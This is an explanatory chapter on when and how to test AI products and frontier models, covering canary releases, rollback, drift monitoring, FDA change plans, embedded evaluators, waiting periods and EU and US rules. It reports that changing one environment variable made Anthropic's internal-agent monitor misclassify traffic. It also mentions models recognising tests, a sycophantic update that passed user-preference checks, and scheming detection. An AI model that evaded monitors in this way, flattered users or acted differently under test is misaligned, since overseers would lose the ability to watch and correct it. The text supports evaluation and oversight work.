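After the new model began sending alerts, the four health systems in the sepsis study kept the old one running as the shadow. It scored the same patients every 15 minutes without sending alerts, which let Wong and colleagues compare the two models on the same cases. However, live alerts can change the outcomes. If a doctor responds to an alert and prevents sepsis, that alert may count as a false alarm. The hospitals had also tuned the new model on their own past patients, which may explain part of its advantage.

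After shadow running, the team can give the new version to a small, random share of users. Engineers call this a *canary release*. Suppose the retailer starts with 1 percent of its 10,000 daily conversations. If the new version fails badly in one conversation in 50, it harms two customers a day instead of 200. The team also sees how people respond. But like a small pilot, a canary release can miss rare faults. It also misses delayed harm, such as fraud that the retailer discovers when it next counts its stock.

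During the release, software can compare complaints, refunds and technical errors between the old and new versions, and stop the release if the new version is worse by a stated amount. Both versions have to run at the same time, because something else, such as the start of a sale, might have caused a difference from last week's results.

With a small group, this comparison can take a long time. Suppose 2 percent of conversations with the old version lead to a complaint. If the new version doubles this to 4 percent, a 1 percent release has an 80 percent chance of revealing the difference within about eight days. If the rate rises only to 2.5 percent, the same release needs about 11 weeks to have the same chance, while a release to half of all customers needs three days. It therefore makes sense to look for serious faults in the 1 percent stage, then widen the release to look for smaller ones.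 The comparison covers only what the team measures. OpenAI's April 2025 update did well on this kind of test because users liked it, even though it was sycophantic.

*Rollback* means returning to the old version, which a team can do before it understands what went wrong. The team needs a saved copy of everything that affects the system's behavior, including the instructions, tool settings and policy documents. It also needs the supplier to keep offering the old model. In 2023 OpenAI maintained old versions for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

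A rollback can't recover refunds that the assistant has already paid. The old version may also be out of date. If the retailer extended its returns period from 30 to 60 days last week, restoring last month's files would make the assistant tell customers 30 days again. Practicing a rollback before launch would probably reveal such problems.

### Monitoring for drift

Gradual release helps with changes the team makes itself. To detect changes by suppliers and customers, the team has to keep measuring after the release is complete.

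The team can check for changes with little effort by asking the system the same questions every day and counting how many answers differ from the reference version's. Chen and colleagues used a similar measure, which can reveal changes that don't show up in the average score. For example, two versions that each score 90 percent can disagree on up to 20 percent of the questions. Since a language model may give different answers even when nothing has changed, the team first has to measure this ordinary variation.

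The fixed questions also help locate the cause of a problem. If the answers suddenly change, something has probably happened to the model, the instructions or a tool. If the answers stay the same while complaints rise, the customers or their questions have probably changed.

Software can also track features of the questions, such as their topic, language and length. An increase in questions about gifts would be a sign that the retailer's tests no longer match what its customers ask. But Vela and colleagues concluded that changes in the data are a poor trigger for rechecking a model. Some of their models stayed accurate for years while the data shifted, and others failed when the data looked stable. A team should therefore measure the quality of the answers even when the questions look normal.

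The most useful thing to measure is whether each decision was right, but this information often comes late. A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a retailer may learn that a refund was fraudulent only months later, if at all.

People who read conversations can find faults that nobody thought to measure. If employees read 100 random conversations a week, they will almost certainly see a fault that affects 5 percent of conversations, but they have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing one that affects one in a thousand. They can also read the riskiest conversations, such as those that led to large refunds. They should keep these separate from the random sample, because this group doesn't show how common a fault is overall. Reviewers can also miss fraud, since a convincing lie looks much like an honest request.

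The team should decide in advance which measurements will trigger a repeat of the full gate. The retailer can't reuse its limit of 0.2 percent, because that is the share of fraud attempts that succeed, and nobody knows how many real customers are attempting fraud. It could instead track refunds as a share of sales, and repeat the full gate if the share rises a tenth above its level before launch. This will catch a new trick only after some customers have used it. It will also miss fraud that replaces honest refunds without raising the total, which is one reason for the retailer's approval to lapse after six months even if the share hasn't risen that much.

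### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for manufacturers that want to improve an AI model repeatedly. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer states in advance which changes it may make, how it will test each one, and what result will allow the change. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a December 2024 version.

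According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a plan has three parts. The description lists the specific changes. The protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the update must achieve and the conditions for rolling it back. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. The manufacturer can then make a listed change without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol exactly. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

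One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, and the share of unstable patients detected must stay within a set margin of the original version's share. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original detects 90 percent and the margin is 2 points. To release the retrained model, the manufacturer must show in testing, with enough confidence, that it detects at least 88 percent. If the model also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise that ability, because the plan didn't include a test for it.

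The manufacturer also has to use the evaluation method set out in its plan. In another example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software for a particular group of patients, as its plan allows, but judges the results against a different standard. The manufacturer will probably need a new application, even though the plan listed the change.

Two rules in the 2024 text would suit other AI products. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the version before it, so small losses can't add up unnoticed. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan.

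*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update under such a plan. Fibresolve is a program that uses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the old model when this information is missing. Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients. The new one detected 44.6 percent of the cases, up from 41.0 percent, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0 percent of the other patients, up from 86.6 percent.

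These improvements may be due to chance, but the plan didn't require any improvement. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original, which were to detect more than 30 percent of cases and correctly clear more than 80 percent of the other patients. The plan also allowed a loss of up to 10 percentage points compared with the old version, and the results ruled out a loss of more than about one. The 10-point margin was generous, because a program that detects 41 percent of cases would catch about a quarter fewer cases if it lost 10 points. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison more precise, but if the manufacturer reuses those patients for every update, the results will gradually become a less reliable guide to how the program performs on other patients.

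Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 (5.4 percent) of the 794 AI devices they identified from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024, 28 of 168 devices (16.7 percent). The two studies used different sets of devices, so the figures don't show a trend.

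Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unknown. One likely barrier is that manufacturers have to specify a change and its test before they know whether they will want to make the change. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes a company has defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

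### Which changes need only a light test

The retailer can write a simpler version of this plan for its assistant, with an automated test for every change and the full gate for only a few. Suppose it makes 200 changes a year, and the full gate costs $5,000 and takes three working days. Running the gate for every change would cost $1 million and take 600 working days. Running a $50 automated test for every change and the full gate for only ten would cost $60,000 and take 30 days. Slow tests also delay repairs, and employees who must wait three days to correct a phone number will be tempted to avoid the process.

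How much testing a change needs depends on what it could affect and how serious a missed fault would be. A light test is enough for a corrected store address in the policy documents. Even one new sentence in the instructions could affect any answer, so the light test for it has to cover every subject the assistant deals with. A new model or a tool that can spend money needs the full gate, however good the automated results are. So does a higher refund limit, because each successful fraud would cost more even if the assistant behaves as before.

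The full gate is worth running when the expected damage it prevents exceeds its cost. If a missed fault would cost the retailer $100,000, a full gate that costs $5,000 is worth running when it has more than a 5 percent chance of finding a fault the light test missed. The retailer can estimate this chance by running both tests for a while. If the full gate finds nothing extra after 60 edits to the instructions, the retailer can be about 95 percent confident that the chance is below 5 percent for edits of that kind. After only 20 edits, the chance could still be almost 14 percent.

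The retailer can also save money by testing several small edits together once a week. If a batch of eight fails because of one edit, the team can find that edit with three more tests by halving the group each time. Urgent repairs can't wait for the weekly batch, so the team may have to release them after a light test and run the full gate later. The retailer should repeat the full gate after a set number of small edits, even if every light test has passed.

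## Outside evaluators, waiting periods and legal deadlines

A developer that tests its own model chooses the tests, their dates and what counts as passing, and it loses money if testing causes a delay. This is the main reason for bringing in outside evaluators and for laws that set some of the timing. Both are changing quickly. In 2025, most outside evaluators had access to a model for a week or two just before launch. By late 2026, some were working inside the companies, and the debate had shifted to how long a company should have to wait before using a new model internally.

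### A few days before launch

Outside evaluators usually test a near-final checkpoint through an API, a connection that lets them send the model requests without holding its weights. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that developers and evaluators have published. These are the main ones from 2025 and 2026:

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time for testing |
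|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
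| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The list can't show how long tests typically last, because it leaves out every test whose length nobody disclosed. An AI model did most of the research for it, with spot checks by miclchen. But the evaluators' problem is well known. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that METR, Apollo Research and the US government's testing center lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

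A few days is enough to run tests that already exist. An evaluator with a prepared set of hacking tasks can start on the first morning, run hundreds of attempts in parallel and compare the results with those of earlier models. Experts can also spend a day or two looking for ways around the safeguards. The US center had one week to test Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days looking for such workarounds.

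Designing a new test takes longer than reusing an old one. Suppose a team needs eight working days to design a test, four to fix its faults, four to run it and four to read the results. That comes to 20 working days, so a team with only three days has to reuse an old test, which may be too easy for the new model or may have leaked. Apollo Research had this problem with Opus 4.6, receiving one checkpoint 12 days before launch and another two days later. It expected the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop and declined to give any formal assessment, which was more useful than reassurance based on old tests would have been.

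Because models increasingly recognize tests, Apollo Research also wants evaluators to have deeper access, including to the model's internal workings, which an ordinary API doesn't show.

Evaluators can get more time by starting on an earlier model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* considered doing most of the institute's testing on "proxy" models, which are available sooner and resemble the one the developer will release. How similar they need to be is still an open question. METR's work on GPT-5 was a compromise, in which it received its first checkpoint four weeks before launch and gave OpenAI preliminary results one week before launch.

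Evaluators who use an API see only the model, however long they have. They can't see whether the company's monitoring covers its internal agents, or whether anyone responds to the alerts. More time with the same access wouldn't have revealed the weaknesses behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded assessment* gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee would have, usually at a desk in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, describes how it could work. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have inspectors on site.

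METR did the first such exercise at a leading AI developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they run) made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so that it was much less likely to monitor them. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and an evaluator with only API access would not have found it.

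METR has also moved away from timing assessments to model launches in other work, publishing a periodic assessment in May 2026 that wasn't tied to one model's release. Periodic reviews suit internal risks better because a company's agents and their permissions can change at any time.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to be continuous. They recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and the alignment of the models throughout their development. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, and a serious incident or material change would prompt a separate investigation. Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, they consider periodic reviews a possible but inferior substitute.

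The developer could remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings just because they look bad, and the evaluators would say whether a removal affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to each report. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and then to a government agency if nobody else dealt with them. The developer would also publish which recommendations it meant to adopt.

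An evaluator's route for escalating concerns matters more than its reports. The warning signs at OpenAI began only about two months before the July break-in, so a quarterly report might have arrived after the damage was done. An evaluator who understood the signs and could go straight to the board of directors might have prevented it.

Apollo Research makes a different argument for outside evaluators, based on trade secrets and expertise. A developer may be unwilling to publish the training details that would prove its model isn't scheming, but a third party could examine them and publish only the conclusion. Detecting scheming also takes different skills from building models, and developers have little commercial reason to acquire them. One specialist group could work for several developers and spread the cost. Apollo accepts that this would work only if such reviews became normal across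 the industry.

Companies reasonably worry that evaluators in the building will overhear things outside their subject, and that some may later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed computers, supervised access and a cooling-off period before evaluators can join a rival. Under US law, certain senior bank examiners already must wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they supervised. Lawyers also worry about what a written finding could lead to. After a breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report.

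Some of the paper's concessions go too far. It mentions exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. A company with something to hide would use such a clause, and readers would never learn what the evaluators had found.

#### What the companies have agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals followed. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. By the time Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic had evaluators at work.

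At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and adds that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force. Until the accord has legal force, a company that signed it can still decide how much its auditors see.

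The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in illustrates the objection in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings. In July and August, people from two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They asked how the company had put together the data they were analyzing and obtained a fuller set of transcripts, but they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Although they had far more access than any API provides, they still couldn't check some of the most important facts.

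A promise of access is of little use until someone specifies what the evaluators may run, which records they may read and who decides when a request is refused. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer grant every request unless it gives a specific reason not to. This is a good default because a list of refusals is useful information.

Outside evaluators are also scarce. Few organizations can do this work, and staff who spend months at one developer aren't available to test another company's model before launch. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments complement a company's own safety processes rather than replace them. This is predictable from an industry body, but the Forum is right that insiders know the systems better. It thinks outsiders help most when a model is near a capability threshold, when a safeguard is new, or when a test needs classified knowledge.

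### Fixed waiting periods

When a test is rushed, it is often because a launch or a research project is waiting for it. A fixed waiting period removes that pressure because the model stays unavailable until the period ends, whatever the test finds.

In November 2026, Anna Wang proposed a waiting period for internal use of new checkpoints in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026). Before using a checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing, a company would have to file its *hash* with an auditor and wait a set number of days. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. It doesn't reveal the weights, but changing any of them produces a different hash, so the auditor can later check whether the model in use is the same one. A legislature would initially set the wait at 10 days and perhaps raise it to 90, since some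 problems take longer to surface, such as those involving groups of agents working together, long tasks and models with memory.

The rule would apply to a family of models once any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its waiting period. A minimum level of ability would exclude harmless models. A company that wrongly said its model wasn't covered would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a model that is already causing damage.

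#### Why training continues during the wait

Wang's rule lets a company keep training a checkpoint while it waits. If training had to pause during each wait, a company would save time by submitting as few checkpoints as possible, and the tests would miss more of what happened between them. Wang also worries that a pause would create an *overhang*. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the pause, and the next run would use them all at once, producing a bigger jump between tested models.

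Suppose a company files a checkpoint every five days and the wait is 10 days. The checkpoint from day 0 becomes available on day 10, and the one from day 5 on day 15. Training continues during the wait, and staff always have a model that is between 10 and 15 days old. With a 90-day wait, the model they use is at least 90 days old. If the length of the tasks a model can do doubles every four months, the newest checkpoint can handle tasks about 6 percent longer than a 10-day-old one can, and about 67 percent longer than a 90-day-old one can.

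The longer wait would also strain the testers. If a company produced a checkpoint every five days, about two would be waiting at any time under a 10-day rule and 18 under a 90-day rule. No company would test all 18 thoroughly. It would probably pick a few and run light tests on the rest. That makes sense, but most checkpoints would then wait 90 days without being tested for that long.

#### Amodei's version

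In November, Amodei also proposed a waiting period, of 60 to 90 days. According to Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), it would apply after a company trains a new frontier model and before it uses that model for its own AI research and development. Wang's rule covers every internal use except safety testing, so it would also stop staff from using the new model to answer email. Amodei's is narrower because its main purpose is to slow the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He calls it "a control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

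Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself. Amodei says the period may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This is much longer than Claude Mythos Preview's 24-hour review early in the year, and it is long enough to repeat a test that failed for technical reasons.

#### How much time a wait costs

Gould and Bostock put both waits into a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They consider these delays small because Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

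The delay is small because research continues with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 20 percent faster. In a 60-day wait, staff using the old model do the work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so the wait delays research by 10 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the same wait delays research by 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows a company most when its models are improving fastest, which is when a slowdown would be most useful.

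The exact figures depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions and deserve little confidence, but the general point is sound. It weakens both the complaint that waiting would severely harm a company and the hope that waiting would gain much time. A wait of 10 or 14 days mostly protects testing.

A developer gives up more by holding back a finished product than by holding back a research tool. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial". More than 100 employees were also moving to safety work.

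#### Rivals and evasion

A company that waits alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Amodei thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, and he wants legislation that puts all American companies under the same limits. That would address competition among American companies but wouldn't bind Chinese ones. If Gould and Bostock are roughly right, though, waiting a few weeks wouldn't give up much of a lead.

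Evasion is a harder problem because a hash can prove which weights a company filed, but not what the company did with them during the wait. Staff could do ordinary research and call it safety testing, or they could put real research problems among the tasks used for reinforcement learning, which Wang's rule allows, and read the model's answers. Someone would have to check the logs, so enforcing the rule requires auditors with access to the company's systems, much like the embedded evaluators that Charnock and colleagues describe.

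The hash can also be too strict. If testers find a small fault on day 9 and engineers fix it with a few hours of training, the repaired model has a new hash and the 10 days start again. A company in a hurry might prefer to keep the faulty version and add a filter. Wang considers starting the clock from an earlier checkpoint if it is similar enough to the final one. This would solve the problem but bring back the question of how similar is enough.

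Neither proposal would have prevented the July break-in, because it happened during a safety test and a waiting period allows safety tests by design. If anything, a waiting period would lead companies to run more of them.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research, and argues that the public should be able to see what the companies have. METR's study of Anthropic found that from late February to late September 2026, the company's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the study's capability index.

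Brinton's rule is simpler to check than a waiting period, since anyone can see whether a model is public. However, it gives a company a strong reason to release a model early, when it may be safe enough for a few hundred monitored researchers but too dangerous for anonymous users. A short wait before internal use, followed by a further safeguard test before release, seems better.

### The EU code

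No law yet requires a waiting period. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most detailed official timetable for testing. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, which covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

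Companies that sign the code agree to run light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that each company sets and justifies. The tests can be automated and don't have to meet the code's standards for rigorous evaluation. If test results, an incident or monitoring after release suggest a problem, the company has to look more closely or carry out a full assessment.

In a full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyzes each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. At a minimum, it must do this before it puts a model on the market and again when something undermines its earlier reasoning. Further training, new tools, more computing power per answer and a serious incident with a similar model can all do this. So can a better test method, because it may show that the model is more capable than earlier tests found.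 If the company changes a model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. It needn't repeat parts that are still valid.

The decision has to include a safety margin. Under the code, this margin should allow for gains in ability after the test, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and people getting around safeguards, but the code gives no number for it. A company could satisfy this requirement with a calculation or with a few vague paragraphs.

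For its most capable models on the market, a company also has to send an updated report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator, at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last one, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. Under the one-month exception, a company might skip a report because its next model is three weeks away and then delay the launch by six weeks, as Anthropic recently did with its next model. The old report would then be two months out of date.

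The company reviews its whole safety framework once a year, starting from a model's release. It checks whether the framework still suits the models it expects to build over the next 12 months, and whether the company has followed the framework. A serious incident or a major change in how the company develops models brings the review forward.

#### Time for evaluators

Under Appendix 3, testers should get enough time to design a test, fix its faults, run it and analyze the results. For most risks and methods, the appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of adequate time, not a strict minimum. This applies to both the company's own evaluators and outside ones. The code requires companies to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified after an early search.

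None of the testing times in the table above reaches twenty business days, or four weeks. METR's three weeks on GPT-5 come closest, while UK AISI had three working days on Opus 4.6, 15 percent of the twenty. This doesn't prove a breach, since the company's own teams may have had longer and other outside tests may have gone unreported. But companies that signed a document calling four weeks appropriate should explain why they give their outside evaluators less time.

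The code also provides for testing after release. Companies should give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't block publication of findings for more than 30 business days. With no launch date to meet, evaluators can design the slow tests they had no time for earlier.

The code's main weakness is that it ties the fixed deadline for a full assessment to a model's market release. Its light tests cover development and internal use, but the research model behind most of the July break-in would never have reached that deadline.

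#### What binds, and since when

The code is voluntary, but the law behind it, the EU's AI Act, obliges companies that offer these models in the EU to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Those duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

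A company that follows the code has a recognized way of showing that it meets these duties. One that hasn't signed, such as Meta, has to show this another way. The six-month reports and the 20 business days are therefore not legal requirements in themselves, but a company that ignores them will have to explain more fully how it meets its duties.

### State laws and the federal framework

The American rules are more about disclosure than testing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment by the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death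 or serious injury.

SB 53 also covers models that never reach the public. Developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). This is one of the few legal deadlines anywhere that doesn't depend on a release. But the provision only requires companies to summarize the assessments they have made. It doesn't specify the tests, and "another reasonable schedule" could allow longer gaps between summaries.

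The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that per training run, so some leading models might not be subject to the duties that apply to each new release, depending on how a company adds up the compute from its runs. The EU's threshold may instead be too broad. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the experts who drafted the code warn that this may soon cover hundreds of models.

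New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is already open for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. In practice, a company that operates in both states will have to have the facts ready by New York's 72-hour deadline.

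Illinois has gone furthest on outside scrutiny. Its SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. The audit covers compliance with the law, so an auditor might confirm that a company ran every test its framework promised without independently testing the model. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass.

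A federal executive order from June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That is about as long as the EU code's 20 business days, but 30 days is the maximum, so the government may get much less time.

The framework is also less voluntary than it sounds. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order says it creates no licensing requirement. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in November to release information about the framework.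 Developers and the public therefore can't look up what the government will test or which result would stop a release.

These testing deadlines apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models, so none of them applies to the retailer with the refund assistant. The table shows who has to do what as of December 5, 2026.

| Who | What | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of the most advanced models in the EU (AI Act) | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | No fixed testing interval | Binding since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
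| Companies that signed the EU code | Light tests | At trigger points they set themselves | Voluntary way of meeting the AI Act |
| Companies that signed the EU code | Full assessment, normally with outside evaluators | Before release and before releasing a material change | Voluntary, as above |
| Companies that signed the EU code | Updated report on their most capable models | At least every six months, with three exceptions | Voluntary, as above |
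| Companies that signed the EU code | Review of the safety framework | Every 12 months, or sooner after a serious incident or major change | Voluntary, as above |
| Large frontier developers (California SB 53) | Published summary of catastrophic risk assessment | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | In force since January 2026 |
| Large frontier developers (California SB 53) | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | In force since January 2026 |
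| Large frontier developers (New York RAISE Act) | Published safety framework and incident reports | Incident reports within 72 hours | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Large frontier developers (Illinois SB 315) | Independent audit of compliance | Every year from 2028 | Law takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Developers of the most advanced models (US executive order) | Government access to the model | Up to 30 days before release | Officially voluntary |
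| Anthropic (its own commitment) | Wait before a new frontier model helps improve future ones | 14 days | Voluntary |

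## Writing an assessment schedule for an AI product

A team that builds a product on someone else's model mostly has to set its own testing deadlines. It can set them in an *assessment schedule*, a document that lists every test the team will run, when it will run each one, and what it will do in response to the result. A spreadsheet with a row for each project stage and each trigger point is enough.

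### What each row contains

Each row needs eleven entries. Most take only a few words, but each prevents a particular mistake.

| Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Stage or trigger point | The supplier changes the model in June, and nobody runs a test until September |
| Decision at stake | The team discusses the score and carries on as before |
| Test, and version tested | The result describes last month's version, and nobody can tell |
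| Threshold | The team decides what counts as a pass after seeing the score |
| Sample size | The team treats twenty good answers as proof of safety |
| Time and budget | The test takes three weeks, and the plan leaves three days for it |
| Owner | Everyone assumes that someone else is running the test |
| Decider | The person who promised the launch date also judges the result |
| Action on failure | The system fails and the team launches it anyway, having planned no alternative |
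| Record kept | Someone complains a year later, and nobody can find out what the team tested |
| Expiry | A two-year-old approval still covers a system that has changed completely |

The action to take after a failed assessment deserves the most thought. It has to be something the team can realistically do, or they will find a reason to ignore the result.

### An invented example

This example is invented, including the benefit rules and figures. A city council wants an assistant on its website to answer the public's questions about housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The assistant will use a supplier's model, the council's guidance documents and a tool that books a call from a benefits officer. It won't have access to anyone's claim. The council expects 3,000 conversations a month.

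The council starts with the people who will use the assistant. Many are pensioners or low-paid workers, and some write in a second language. Others are asking for a relative, and a few are about to lose their homes. Officers then list how a wrong answer could harm these people. If the assistant tells an eligible pensioner that her savings are too high, she may go without help for months. If it gives someone the wrong appeal deadline, he may lose the right to appeal. A tenant told that she needn't report a pay rise may end up in debt when the council reclaims the overpayment. A wrong opening time is less serious because it only leads to a wasted journey.

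The council uses this list to define seriously wrong advice as an answer that would cause a person who followed it to lose money, a legal right or a home. Two officers grade each answer separately, and a third settles any disagreement.

The council wants fewer than 0.5 percent of cases to result in seriously wrong advice. It chose this limit because an audit of its phone line had found a rate of about 1 percent. Even at 0.5 percent, 15 people a month would get seriously wrong advice. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the limit, the council needs about 600 independent, representative cases with no failures (0.995^600 ≈ 0.05). Officers draw the cases at random from the past year's calls and emails, because rewording 60 questions ten times each wouldn't produce such a sample.

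A random sample contains few of the people a mistake would harm most. If 5 percent of enquiries come from people facing eviction, 600 cases will include about 30 of them. Thirty cases without a failure show only that the failure rate for this group is below about 10 percent. The council therefore adds a separate test of 150 eviction cases, all of which the assistant must refer to an officer. If it refers all 150, the council can be 95 percent confident that the assistant misses fewer than 2 percent of such cases.

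The first half of the schedule covers the tests. The costs include only officers' time, at £30 an hour and an assumed six minutes to grade each answer.

| Stage | Decision | Test and version | Sample size | Threshold | Time and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Which supplier's model to use, if any | Two candidate models, given the council's guidance | 60 past questions for each model | At most 6 seriously wrong | 24 hours, £720 |
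| Prototype | Whether to connect the booking tool | Prototype with its written instructions | 150 questions covering every subject | At most 3 seriously wrong | 30 hours, £900 |
| Integration | Whether to start a pilot with the public | Complete system | 150 eviction cases and 100 attempts to hijack the assistant | All eviction cases reach an officer, and no hijacking succeeds | 20 hours, £600 |
| Pilot | Whether to go on to the launch test | Pilot version, with an officer approving every answer | 300 conversations over four weeks | At most 2 draft answers seriously wrong | 50 hours, £1,500 |
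| Launch | Whether the assistant may answer without approval | The exact version that will go live | 600 new cases | None seriously wrong | 120 hours, £3,600, over 15 working days |
| Monthly operation | Whether to keep the assistant running | Live version | 100 random conversations | Fewer than 2 seriously wrong in six months | 20 hours, £600 |
| Supplier update | Whether to switch to the new model | Complete system with the new model | 600 reserve cases | None seriously wrong | 120 hours, £3,600, over 15 working days |
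| Retirement | Whether to switch the assistant off | The web page and phone line that will replace it | 50 test enquiries | All reach the right page or an officer | 5 hours, £150 |

The second half covers the people responsible and what they do with the result.
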